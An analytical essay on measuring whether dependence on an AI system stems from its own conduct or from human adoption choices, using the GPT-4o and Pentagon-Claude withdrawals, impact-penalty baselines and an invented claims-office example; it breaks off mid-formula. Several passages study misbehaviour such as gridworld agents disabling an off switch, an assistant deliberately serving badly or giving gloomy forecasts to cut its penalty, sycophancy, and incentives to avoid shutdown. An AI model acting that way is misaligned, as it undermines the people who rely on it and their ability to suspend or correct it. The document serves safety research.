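# Attributing rising dependence on AI to the system's actions or to human adoption choices

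## Why a safety guarantee must ask who caused dependence on an AI system

When somebody switches off an AI system, work piles up for the people and firms that rely on it, and the staff who once did that work by hand may have left or forgotten how. This matters for safety because most plans for keeping AI systems under human control assume that someone can suspend, restrict or correct a system that misbehaves. The more a suspension disrupts, the stronger the reasons to postpone it. A regulator or developer might therefore treat growing reliance as a hazard in itself and set a limit on it. But reliance grows partly because of what the system does and partly because people decide to adopt it, so anyone who wants to hold the system to a limit has to separate the two.

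The *enforcement cost* of a safety constraint is what people lose when it is enforced, for example when the system is suspended for a week. It can include lost income, delays, mistakes and distress. *Dependence* means that the enforcement cost is high. By this definition, people can use a system heavily without depending on it. An office that runs every letter through a translation program would lose almost nothing from a suspension if an equally good program were readily available. The *attributable cost* is the part of the enforcement cost that a given method assigns to the system's own conduct, and it varies between methods.

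The most extreme case is a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this could result from dependence that accumulates gradually, without a disaster to start it. They add that delegation alone does not lead to this loss, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. The enforcement cost roughly measures how feasible replacement is. So far, the evidence comes from much smaller cases.

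### Two costly withdrawals

OpenAI removed its language model GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in August 2025, when it released the successor, GPT-5. Users protested at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit user who credited the old model with help through anxiety and depression, in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes. Within days the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. The company gave its newer models more personality and more settings for tone, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Small (2026) reported in *Entrepreneur* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it.

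The reversal in August is the stronger evidence, because the protest changed what the company did. The petition suggests that a loss can fall heavily on a few people while the average user notices nothing, a pattern that usage figures hide. It is hard to say who caused the attachment. According to Small, critics called GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users whatever the consequences, and a system that flatters people gives them a reason to come back. But the users also chose to treat a general-purpose chatbot as a confidant.

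A larger case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the US military approved for its classified networks. Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and in early March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude after a six-month phase-out. The Pentagon seems to have allowed the delay because it depended on Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also did not want troops "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations" (Fortune, 2026).

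Air Force Times (2026) described what removal involved. Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data. The contractor Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, because they included workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

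Most of the work of replacing Claude lay outside the model itself. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. The slow part was rewiring whatever people had built around Claude and retraining those who had learned its quirks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

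Some of the forecasts from March turned out too gloomy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90% of the work had moved by September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that Maven had moved months earlier and that its users preferred the newer ChatGPT. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to call the result a success, and contractors who faced the rebuilding had reasons to complain, so the size of the loss can't be established from either account. The staff who had bet on a reprieve did not get one from the federal appeals court, which upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

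In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in March, Michael recalled telling the leadership that "we're potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative." The Pentagon responded by adding suppliers. By May it had agreements with eight AI developers, and Michael promised never again to rely on a single one, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). With eight suppliers, suspending any one of them disrupts less, because the work can move to the others. Suspending all of them together is as disruptive as before, and more so if staff meanwhile use AI for more of their work. A policy can therefore reduce dependence on one system while dependence on AI systems in general grows, so a safety rule has to specify which one it limits. The first matters if a single model turns out to be faulty, and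 the second matters if every available model has the same fault.

The Pentagon case also shows that several parties can contribute to one enforcement cost. Kahn described Claude there as closer to a chatbot than an autonomous agent, with no connection to weapons. Staff built the workflows. The military's own security reviews made every replacement slow, and Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake. One official told Vincent of an order that the official's own team run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. That order came from a manager, and it raises dependence on AI in general. The system's performance also contributed, since people built on Claude because they found it better than the alternatives.

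### What a guarantee consists of

A developer might respond to such cases with surveys and tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for AI systems on which lives or infrastructure depend. These systems should have a quantitative safety guarantee at least as demanding as the certification of aircraft or nuclear power plants. The proposal has three components.

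- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world outside it.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, within the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

Ideally, the certificate is a proof that the system always meets the specification. If no proof can be found, the certificate may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves as the verifier uses more computation. In automated medical research, for example, the specification could limit how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would predict each molecule's effects on the body, and the verifier would approve only molecules within that limit.

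Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, which is not enough to assess dependence because dependence is not a property of outputs. The same completed insurance file does no damage in an office full of practised clerks but may help to create dependence in one where nobody has settled a claim unaided for a year. Testing has a related weakness, because people change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record no longer shows that the car is safe if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

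A guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it, and the paper includes a simple calculation of this effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a model of an office fails with probability at most one in a thousand each week, that lower bound is about 95% over a 52-week year. Real offices are harder to model than this suggests because they contain people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest listing the behaviours a person might show without assigning them probabilities. They also accept weaker models of a system's social surroundings than of its hardware.

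Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If the specification limits enforcement cost, a manager's decision to dismiss staff is relevant, and the world model must include it whether or not the system contributed to it. The specification determines whether the decision counts against the system.

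One of the paper's first examples of a specification is that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Stating this formally requires definitions of harm and causation. The paper concedes that neither is easy to define, and cites proposals by Judea Pearl, Joseph Halpern (one of its own authors) and others. Replacing harm with a high enforcement cost makes the first definition more manageable, since people can at least try to state a loss in dollars, but it doesn't make causation any easier to define.

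### States, policies and "what if" questions

A few terms from the study of causation are enough to state the difficulty. A *state* describes the modelled world at one moment, including who works in the office, what they can still do by hand, and how many claims are waiting. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each state it may encounter. The *world model* takes a starting state and a policy and gives the states that follow, or a range of possible states where the outcome is uncertain.

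A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "The clerks would still have their skills if the assistant had shown its working." Nobody can observe the events it describes, because they never happened.

A *structural causal model* makes it possible to compute such claims. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, describing how that variable arises from its causes. To find out what a change would have done, the analyst first uses the known facts to work out the background circumstances of the case, then replaces one equation with a fixed value, leaves the others alone and recalculates everything downstream. The equations run only from cause to effect. For example, low air pressure brings rain and also moves the needle of a barometer, so the needle is a good predictor of rain. Pushing the needle by hand does not change the weather,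 and the model gives the right answer because no equation leads from the needle to the rain.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow safety specifications to contain counterfactual queries of this kind. They note that reward functions, the scores engineers commonly use to define an AI system's goals, typically cannot express such queries. Their framework can therefore include a rule about harm attributable to the system, but someone would still have to supply the equations.

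### The claims office

An invented example shows what those equations would have to contain. An insurer introduces an AI assistant that settles claims. The enforcement cost is the loss from suspending the assistant for one week, in thousands of dollars. During the pilot it is 10, because the clerks can go back to settling claims themselves.

Two things can then raise it. The clerks' skills can fade, and the insurer can dismiss the reserve clerks, a group it keeps on the payroll to step in when the assistant is down. After a year the cost depends on both:

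| | Reserve clerks kept | Reserve clerks dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| **Skills kept** | 40 | 70 |
| **Skills faded** | 50 | 100 |

Even in the best case, the cost has risen from 10 to 40 because the insurer has taken on more customers and moved its claims records onto the assistant's software, as it had planned before the pilot. Loss of skill adds only 10 while the reserve clerks can help. The same loss adds 30 once they have gone, because only the remaining clerks can then do the work.

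The assistant contributes in two ways. It finishes files without showing its working, so the clerks get no practice in reasoning about claims and their skills fade. In month 3, it also advises the managers to dismiss the reserve clerks, which they do in month 12. The enforcement cost at the end of the year is 100.

### A limit on total cost and a limit on attributable cost

Suppose a regulator forbids any enforcement cost above 80, whatever its origin. The insurer's cost is 100, so the assistant is in violation, and the regulator does not need to know why the clerks left. The regulator still has to compare a week with the assistant to a week without it, but a drill can show the difference by suspending the assistant for a week and counting the losses.

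The insurer could push a blameless assistant over this limit by dismissing staff and connecting more and more software on its own initiative. An assistant can also behave badly without exceeding the limit. If the managers had kept the reserve clerks, the cost would have been 50, well within the limit, even though the assistant had still eroded the clerks' skills. There are good arguments for limiting the total anyway, mainly that a suspension does just as much harm whoever is to blame, but someone who wants to regulate the assistant's behaviour will want a limit that depends on that behaviour.

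Let C(s) stand for the enforcement cost in state s. The simplest rule on attributable cost takes the actual state and subtracts the cost in the state that would have come about if the assistant had behaved differently:

attributable cost = C(actual state) − C(alternative state)

Suppose the regulator caps this difference at 50 and uses as the alternative an assistant that shows its working and never advises dismissals. The first term is 100. To calculate the second, the regulator needs three equations. The first is for skills, which fade if the assistant hides its working and last otherwise. The second is for the cost, which follows from the table. The third is for the managers' decision, which depends on the advice they receive and on their own inclinations, and the known facts are not enough to specify it.

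If the managers dismissed the reserve clerks only because the assistant advised it, then under the better-behaved assistant they would have kept the clerks, the clerks would have kept their skills, and the cost would have been 40. The attributable cost is then 100 − 40 = 60, and the assistant has broken the rule. If the managers wanted a smaller payroll from the start and would have dismissed the clerks without any advice, the cost under the better-behaved assistant would have been 70. The attributable cost is then 100 − 70 = 30, and the assistant has complied.

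Both stories fit everything the regulator has observed: the advice in month 3, the dismissals in month 12, and the cost of 100. The managers may have spent the nine months in between acting on the advice, or they may have ignored it and been waiting for the next budget. A drill can't settle this, because it measures the cost in the office as it is now, not as it would have been without the advice. A budget drawn up before month 3 that already left out the reserve clerks would favour the second story. So would similar offices where the assistant gave no such advice and the clerks were dismissed anyway, though these would show what managers tend to do rather than what these managers would have done. Such evidence supports or undermines a claim about what caused the dismissals, and the regulator cannot begin the subtraction without a claim of that kind.

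A guarantee issued before the assistant goes into service requires even more. To certify a limit on total cost, the verifier needs a world model that predicts what happens under the assistant's actual policy. A limit on attributable cost also requires a prediction for the alternative policy. Later observations cannot directly correct this second prediction, because the insurer will never run the alternative policy in the same office over the same year.

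The calculation also depended on an assumption about which alternative to subtract. One candidate is an assistant that showed its working but gave no advice. The regulator could instead have chosen an assistant that did nothing, or the office as it was during the pilot. Nothing in the table of costs favors one of these over the others.

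## Three baselines: the starting state, a system that never acts, and one idle step

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, faced the problem of choosing a baseline well before anyone built claims assistants. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room will walk through a vase on the shortest path if its designer forgot to mention vases, and no designer can mention everything. One remedy is to penalise the agent for any change to its surroundings, but the designer then has to choose what to compare the surroundings with.

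This research produced three standard baselines. Two have already come up as options for the regulator, namely the office as it was during the pilot and an assistant that never acted. The third is an assistant that worked as usual until a moment ago and then did nothing for one step.

### The penalty and its baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a group at the AI laboratory DeepMind, write the agent's total reward at step t as

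r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The baseline state is b, the function d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and the weight β sets how much deviation matters compared with the task. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out making one. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the broken eggs, but the second or two that a robot saves by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

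To define the baselines, let I(s) be the state that follows s when the system does nothing for one step.

- The *starting-state baseline* is bₜ = s₀, the world as it was at deployment.
- The *inaction baseline* is bₜ = Iᵗ(s₀), the state that results from applying I to the starting state t times. The system has done nothing since deployment, and everybody else has carried on.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁). The system has acted as it really did up to the previous step and then done nothing.

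The three baselines differ in how much history they include. The starting state includes none, the inaction baseline includes what the rest of the world has done since deployment, and the stepwise baseline also includes everything the system did before its latest action.

The designer must also choose the deviation measure d. *Relative reachability* is the average loss, over all possible states, in how easily the agent can still reach them, compared with the baseline. *Attainable utility* replaces states with a set of goals and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve each of them has changed. Both belong to a family that adds up differences in value between two states. Some members count only losses, and others count change in either direction. For the claims office, one source of value is enough:

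d(s; b) = max(C(s) − C(b), 0)

This is the subtraction from the previous section, with negative results set to zero. The remaining difference is that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas a cap of 50 holds however much reward the assistant gets. A regulator who wants a guarantee therefore needs the cap, though a developer training an assistant may prefer the penalty.

### Sushi, vases and an off switch

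Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures on gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores from 0, for the behaviour the test was meant to expose, to 1, for the behaviour the designer wanted.

In the Sushi task, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt. If the customer had eaten it, the world could never have returned to its starting state. Blocking a change that somebody else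 would have made, in order to stay close to the baseline, is called *interference*. With either inaction baseline, the agents scored close to 1, since the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too.

The Vase task uses a similar belt, but the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for lifting the vase off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized at every remaining step. Agents with the version of relative reachability that also counts delays collected their reward, then put the vase back on the belt, and scored 0. Undoing the effects of one's own work to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*. A version that counted only irreversible losses avoided it, because the agent can always put the vase back. The starting-state and stepwise baselines did well with every measure. The stepwise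 baseline penalizes lifting the vase only once, at the same moment as the reward, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled it if their relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty counted only losses, but left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. This is probably because disabling the switch keeps options open that would otherwise close, and a penalty that counts only losses ignores that gain. The group reported no stepwise results of its own for this test, and the effect did not appear in a different test where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

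A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), formally defines interference. A side-effects term gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, when that term is its only reward, the agent can do better than by following the baseline policy from the start. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this on the Sushi task with agents that earned extra reward for keeping future tasks achievable. The exact version of this agent took the dish in every episode when it had no baseline, and never took it when the extra reward covered only tasks that would also have been achievable had the agent done nothing.

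### Side effects of language-model agents

These earlier experiments used agents that pushed boxes around a grid. Recent tests of language-model agents mostly check the agent's changes against a list of permissions instead of comparing them with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counted changes on tasks that required only finding information, where any change is unwarranted, and found them in 9 of 465 cases for one type of agent and 2 of 466 for another.

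Checking actions against a list of permissions works well for a misdirected email, but it would reveal nothing wrong in the claims office. The insurer authorised the assistant to settle claims, and when the assistant settles them without showing its working, it changes only records it is allowed to change. The advice to dismiss the reserve clerks is a message, quite possibly one that the managers asked for. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) observes that current side-effect evaluations concentrate on calls that change stored data, and shows that reading something can also do damage. None of these tests runs long enough to show whether clerks lose the ability to settle claims themselves.

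Theoretical work still uses the older penalties. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds an extension of attainable utility into a design for agents that let people correct them. But recent work on language-model agents has not measured slowly growing dependence against any of the three baselines, so judging the baselines' merits requires working through a case.

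### The office as it was during the pilot

The table gives each baseline's charge after a year in the claims office. The last column is for an office where the managers keep the reserve clerks and a blameless assistant shows its working and gives no advice about staff.

| Baseline | Cost in the baseline | Charge to the actual assistant | Charge to a blameless assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | 10 | 90 | 30 |
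| **Inaction** | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| **Stepwise inaction, monthly, ignoring differences below 1** | Close to the actual cost | 0 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline is the easiest to apply, since the regulator can measure the cost of 10 during the pilot and doesn't need to model a hypothetical world. Its charge of 90 includes 30 that came from the insurer's own plans, and a blameless assistant is charged that 30 too. If the managers then dismiss the reserve clerks on their own initiative, the cost with the blameless assistant rises to 70 and its charge to 60, which breaks a rule that caps the charge at 50.

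An assistant trained to keep this charge low would have a reason to keep the office small. It could find fault with every plan for moving the records, or give the managers gloomy forecasts about new customers. This is the same problem as in the sushi example, except that the assistant interferes with the insurer's business plan instead of a customer's lunch. The assistant would also have a reason to discourage the dismissals, where interference is harder to condemn. A regulator would welcome an assistant that truthfully warned the managers how much a suspension would cost once the reserve clerks had gone, but an assistant that exaggerated the danger would lower its charge by just as much.

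The formal test for interference does not detect this incentive to obstruct, because it removes the assistant's task reward. The assistant can then stop working. The clerks take the claims back, the enforcement cost falls below 10, and the charge is zero, so the assistant gains nothing by obstructing anyone. The incentive appears only when the assistant also earns a reward for settling claims, because it then has to keep the cost down while staying in use.

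The starting-state baseline can also be too lenient. Suppose a second assistant replaces the first after month 12. Its starting cost is 100, so it could keep the office in that condition for years with a charge of zero. Successors like this are common. When ChatGPT replaced Claude in the Pentagon's Maven software, the operation was already organised around a language model.

### An assistant that never acted

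In the Sushi task, the inaction baseline avoids penalizing the agent for other people's choices because the customer eats the sushi with or without the agent. But people would not come to depend on an assistant that never acts. If the assistant had done nothing since deployment, the insurer would have left the clerks at their desks, and suspending the assistant for a week would have cost nothing. The attributable cost is therefore 100 − 0 = 100, or 40 − 0 = 40 for a blameless assistant. Whatever the assistant does, its attributable cost equals the total enforcement cost, so the rule on attributable cost becomes a limit on total cost.

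The result depends on which dependence the regulator measures. If C stood for the cost of suspending all AI systems, the baseline would include whatever assistant the insurer had bought instead, and the charge could be far smaller. In the comments on her blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020), Krakovna explained that the baseline stands for what happens by default, and that comparing against it filters out effects the agent did not cause. But if the regulator measures dependence on one system, subtracting the baseline filters out nothing in the claims office.

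Since the charge equals the total cost of suspending the assistant, the assistant can lower it only by making itself easier to do without. It can retrain the clerks, which restores their skills and cuts the cost from 100 to 70. It can also work so slowly and carelessly that the insurer returns to manual processing, which cuts the cost to zero. Both are offsetting, but under the inaction baseline retraining the clerks lowers the charge by only 30, while working badly lowers it by 100.

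Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose separating good offsetting from bad by asking whether the effect being offset is part of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because leaving the door open was not part of its task. An agent that rescues a vase should not put it back on the belt, because rescuing it was the task. In the office, retraining passes this test, since the insurer never asked for clerks who can't settle claims, and deliberate bad service fails it. Reliance itself is only partly an effect of the task. An insurer that pays for a machine to settle its claims intends its clerks to stop settling them, and part of the lost practice follows from that intention. The rest follows from the hidden working, which nobody requested.

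The same paper suggests using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the agent receives its reward in every state where the vase is intact, and not just at the moment of rescue, it has no reason to break the vase afterwards. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. First, a continuing reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of the rewarded states. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward. Settling claims is an example, because new files arrive every morning. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the work is done has a reason to avoid being shut down, which is a serious problem for a rule meant to keep shutdown feasible.

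As a compromise, Vika considers restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. This suits tasks with rare rewards. An assistant rewarded for every settled claim would restart the baseline many times a day, making the comparison almost the same as the stepwise one.

Lindner and colleagues would instead draw a graph of causes and effects. The agent could not undo the consequences of its goal, but could undo anything else. This may work for the vase. In the claims office, the clerks' lost practice is partly a consequence of the goal, because they no longer handle the files that the assistant settles. The agent would therefore have to leave in place some of the dependence that the regulator wants to reduce.

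Offsetting also becomes more harmful with time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accept a short-term incentive to tidy up but warn against reversing changes made long ago, because people may since have made decisions based on them. In month 1, the insurer would barely notice if the assistant stopped working. A year later, the insurer has taken on customers it cannot serve by hand and has let its reserve clerks go. If the assistant then withdrew its service to return the world to the inaction baseline, it would cause the loss that the rule was supposed to prevent.

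### One idle month at a time

According to Vika, by mid-2020 researchers regarded the stepwise inaction baseline as the best choice because it encourages neither interference nor offsetting. In the claims office, it has the opposite problem from the inaction baseline and can result in no penalty.

Suppose the regulator compares the office at the end of each month with how it would be if the assistant had been idle that month, and ignores differences below 1 because nobody can measure the costs more finely. New customers arrive in both cases, so the insurer's planned growth cancels out. The clerks, however, would get a month of practice if the assistant were idle. While the reserve clerks are available to help, the clerks' loss of skill adds 10 to the enforcement cost over the year, or about 0.83 a month if the loss is even. Each monthly difference is below 1, so the assistant is never charged,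 even though it completely erodes the clerks' skills.

Suppose the managers dismiss the reserve clerks on the last day of month 12, after that month's comparison. By the next comparison, the clerks' skills have faded as far as they will, so another idle month makes no difference to them. The reserve clerks are gone in both versions. The managers read the advice nine months earlier, and they still remember it after one idle month. The cost has risen from 10 to 100, yet the charge for every month is zero.

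This result depends on timing. If the dismissals had come just before the twelfth comparison, that month's lost practice would have counted at the steeper rate that applies without reserve clerks, giving 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, and the assistant would have exceeded the tolerance. Even then, it would have been penalized 2.5 for a year that added 90.

There is a known way to stop harm from escaping in small steps. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging each action of an AI agent a price, like an insurance premium, for the risk it adds compared with a safe default fixed in advance. The default for sending an email, for example, is to save a draft. The price depends on the exposure that earlier actions have already built up. If E is that exposure and an action adds ΔE, the price is

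Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ converts exposure into a charge. When one adds up the prices of a series of actions, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(final exposure) − Φ(initial exposure). The agent pays the same total however finely it divides its work. With lost skill as the exposure and Φ as its cost, the twelve monthly charges add up to 10, and a tolerance of 1 for the running total runs out in month 2.

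Chen's theorem assumes that everyone can observe the exposure and that the contract specifies which part of it belongs to the agent. That may be reasonable for lost practice, which the insurer could test once a month. But for the dismissals, the regulator is still trying to determine which part belongs to the agent, and the theorem assumes this is already known.

### Advice that takes nine months to act

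The advice escapes because the monthly comparison looks only at the present, and in month 3 no clerk has left yet. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) met the same difficulty with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole when the regulator compares the two worlds, and by the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline contains a broken vase as well. Their solution is the *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the system does nothing from a given state onward. One runs a rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state and compares the two futures. Applied to enforcement cost, their formula gives a state the value

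(1 − γ) · [C(s) + γC(I(s)) + γ²C(I²(s)) + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count.

Suppose the managers at the claims office act only because of the advice. The rollout from the actual month 3 then leads to dismissals in month 12, while the rollout from a month 3 without advice does not. Suppose also that the dismissals permanently add 30 to the enforcement cost, the gap between 40 and 70 in the table of costs. They take effect nine steps after the advice, so the penalty for giving it is 30 × γ⁹. With γ = 0.9 the penalty is about 12, far above the tolerance. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.06, which is again within the tolerance. Whether the regulator catches slow effects therefore depends on the value chosen for γ.

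The charge also depends on the managers. If they would have dismissed the clerks anyway, both rollouts contain the dismissals and the charge is zero. Where the world model gives only probabilities, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue against taking an average. They imagine a visitor who, one time in ten, will knock over a vase. An agent should not interfere in that one case and should take care of the vase in the other nine, so the right comparison is with what this visitor would have done on this occasion. They see no clear way to compute that outside a simulation, where the programmer can replay the same random events. The regulator likewise has no clear way to compute what a particular group of managers would have done.

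Suppose the rollouts do catch the advice, and the assistant receives a penalty of 12. In month 5 it tells the managers to keep the reserve clerks after all, and they agree. The stepwise baseline in month 5 is an office where the advice stands and the dismissals are on their way, so the retraction counts as an improvement. A measure that records only increases in cost gives no credit for improvements, so the assistant ends up with the same penalty as one that lets the advice stand. If the regulator instead penalised change in either direction, as attainable utility does, the retraction would add a penalty of 30 × 0.9⁷, or about 14, which is more than the penalty for the bad advice.

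Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a door that the agent must open to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna adds the example of a car that accelerates towards a distant red light. The agent is penalized in advance for running over a pedestrian, whether or not it later stops. By the time it approaches the crossing, driving on is the default, and the agent would probably be penalized for braking. Commenting on the post, Stuart Armstrong called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. A plan to open the door and then close it looks best at the outset, but the penalty gives the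 agent no reason to complete it.

Because of such cases, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend running the inaction baseline from the beginning of the episode. The retraction then lowers the penalty from 100 to 50, because the reserve clerks are still there at the end of the year and the cost is 50. But the regulator again has a baseline that penalizes the assistant for everything.

### When doing nothing does the damage

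The literature on side effects recognised early that idleness may be harmful, but all of these comparisons except the starting state treat it as harmless or at least neutral. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, a test environment for side effects, point out that an agent driving a car might compare its options with one idle step and conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is least disruptive. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in this car receives no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too.

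Running the inaction baseline from the start does not always help. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so inaction from the first moment is as dangerous as inaction later. The same problem arises with the second claims assistant, which arrives when the office already has an enforcement cost of 100.

When the first assistant arrived, the office could manage without it, so it could safely do nothing. That changed as people came to rely on it. After a year, an idle week costs the insurer 100. If a regulator judged the quality of the service against an idle assistant, errors that cost 20 a week would look like a benefit of 80. As people depend more on a system, the idle baseline gets worse, which makes the system's poor work look better by comparison.

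A penalty on change in either direction has the reverse effect. In month 12, settling the day's claims has a very different result from leaving them, so ordinary work attracts a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe this as an incentive to inaction. If the weight β is high, the agent stops acting, which is the worst thing the claims assistant could do. If β is low enough to let the agent work, the penalty may no longer restrain the side effects that matter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, but its guarantee assumes that the default action causes no loss, which is no longer true of an idle claims assistant.

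Rollouts make the difficulty worse. Computing the enforcement cost C(s) already requires simulating a week in which the assistant does nothing, and an inaction rollout continues that same withdrawal indefinitely. The regulator wanted to know how the advice given in month 3 affects the cost of a later suspension, but the rollout simulates suspending the assistant in month 3 and leaving it off.

Taken literally, this invalidates the calculation above. After a few months without the assistant, the insurer has either recovered or bought another one, so the enforcement cost of suspending the idle software for one more week is zero in both rollouts, and so is the difference. The calculation produced a charge of 12 only by using costs from a table that describes a working assistant. The managers would also probably not dismiss the reserve clerks in month 12 if the assistant had been idle since month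 3, whatever it had advised before. A realistic rollout would therefore predict no dismissals, and the calculation would miss the effect of the advice.

A regulator could avoid this by measuring the insurer's losses during the rollout instead of its enforcement cost at the end. The world model would then have to predict how people cope with a long withdrawal, including how soon the managers notice, whether they can rehire, and which customers leave first. The office has never experienced such a withdrawal, and a one-week drill would reveal little about the sixth month.

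Lindner and colleagues object to inaction rollouts for another reason. A rollout allows the agent one action and then freezes it, so the agent can't finish anything that takes several steps. Suppose the claims assistant spends two months moving records from an old database to a new one. After the first month, half the files are in each, and a rollout from that point predicts that the office will have trouble finding records indefinitely, although the assistant would have finished the job a month later. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy. This removes the unrealistic withdrawal from the actual branch, but the baseline branch still needs a rule for what the assistant does.

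The rule could describe acceptable conduct instead of idleness. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest a baseline that follows the road, but they note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

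## Choosing a reference policy for a system that is meant to be used

A patient who complains about a careless surgeon is comparing the surgeon with a competent one, not with having no surgeon. The regulator of a claims assistant can likewise compare the office with how it would be if the assistant provided acceptable service. The description of that service is a *reference policy*. It avoids the absurd results of an idle baseline, in which the assistant does nothing, but somebody has to write it, and small differences in wording can decide whether the assistant has broken the rule.

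### Harm compared with a stated default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give this kind of comparison a formula. They start from a common philosophical definition, on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Read literally, this compares the action with doing nothing. Richens and colleagues instead let whoever asks the question name a default action or policy, such as a placebo when the question is about a drug, or standard clinical practice when it is about negligence. The harm done by action a in circumstances x, with outcome y, is

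h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

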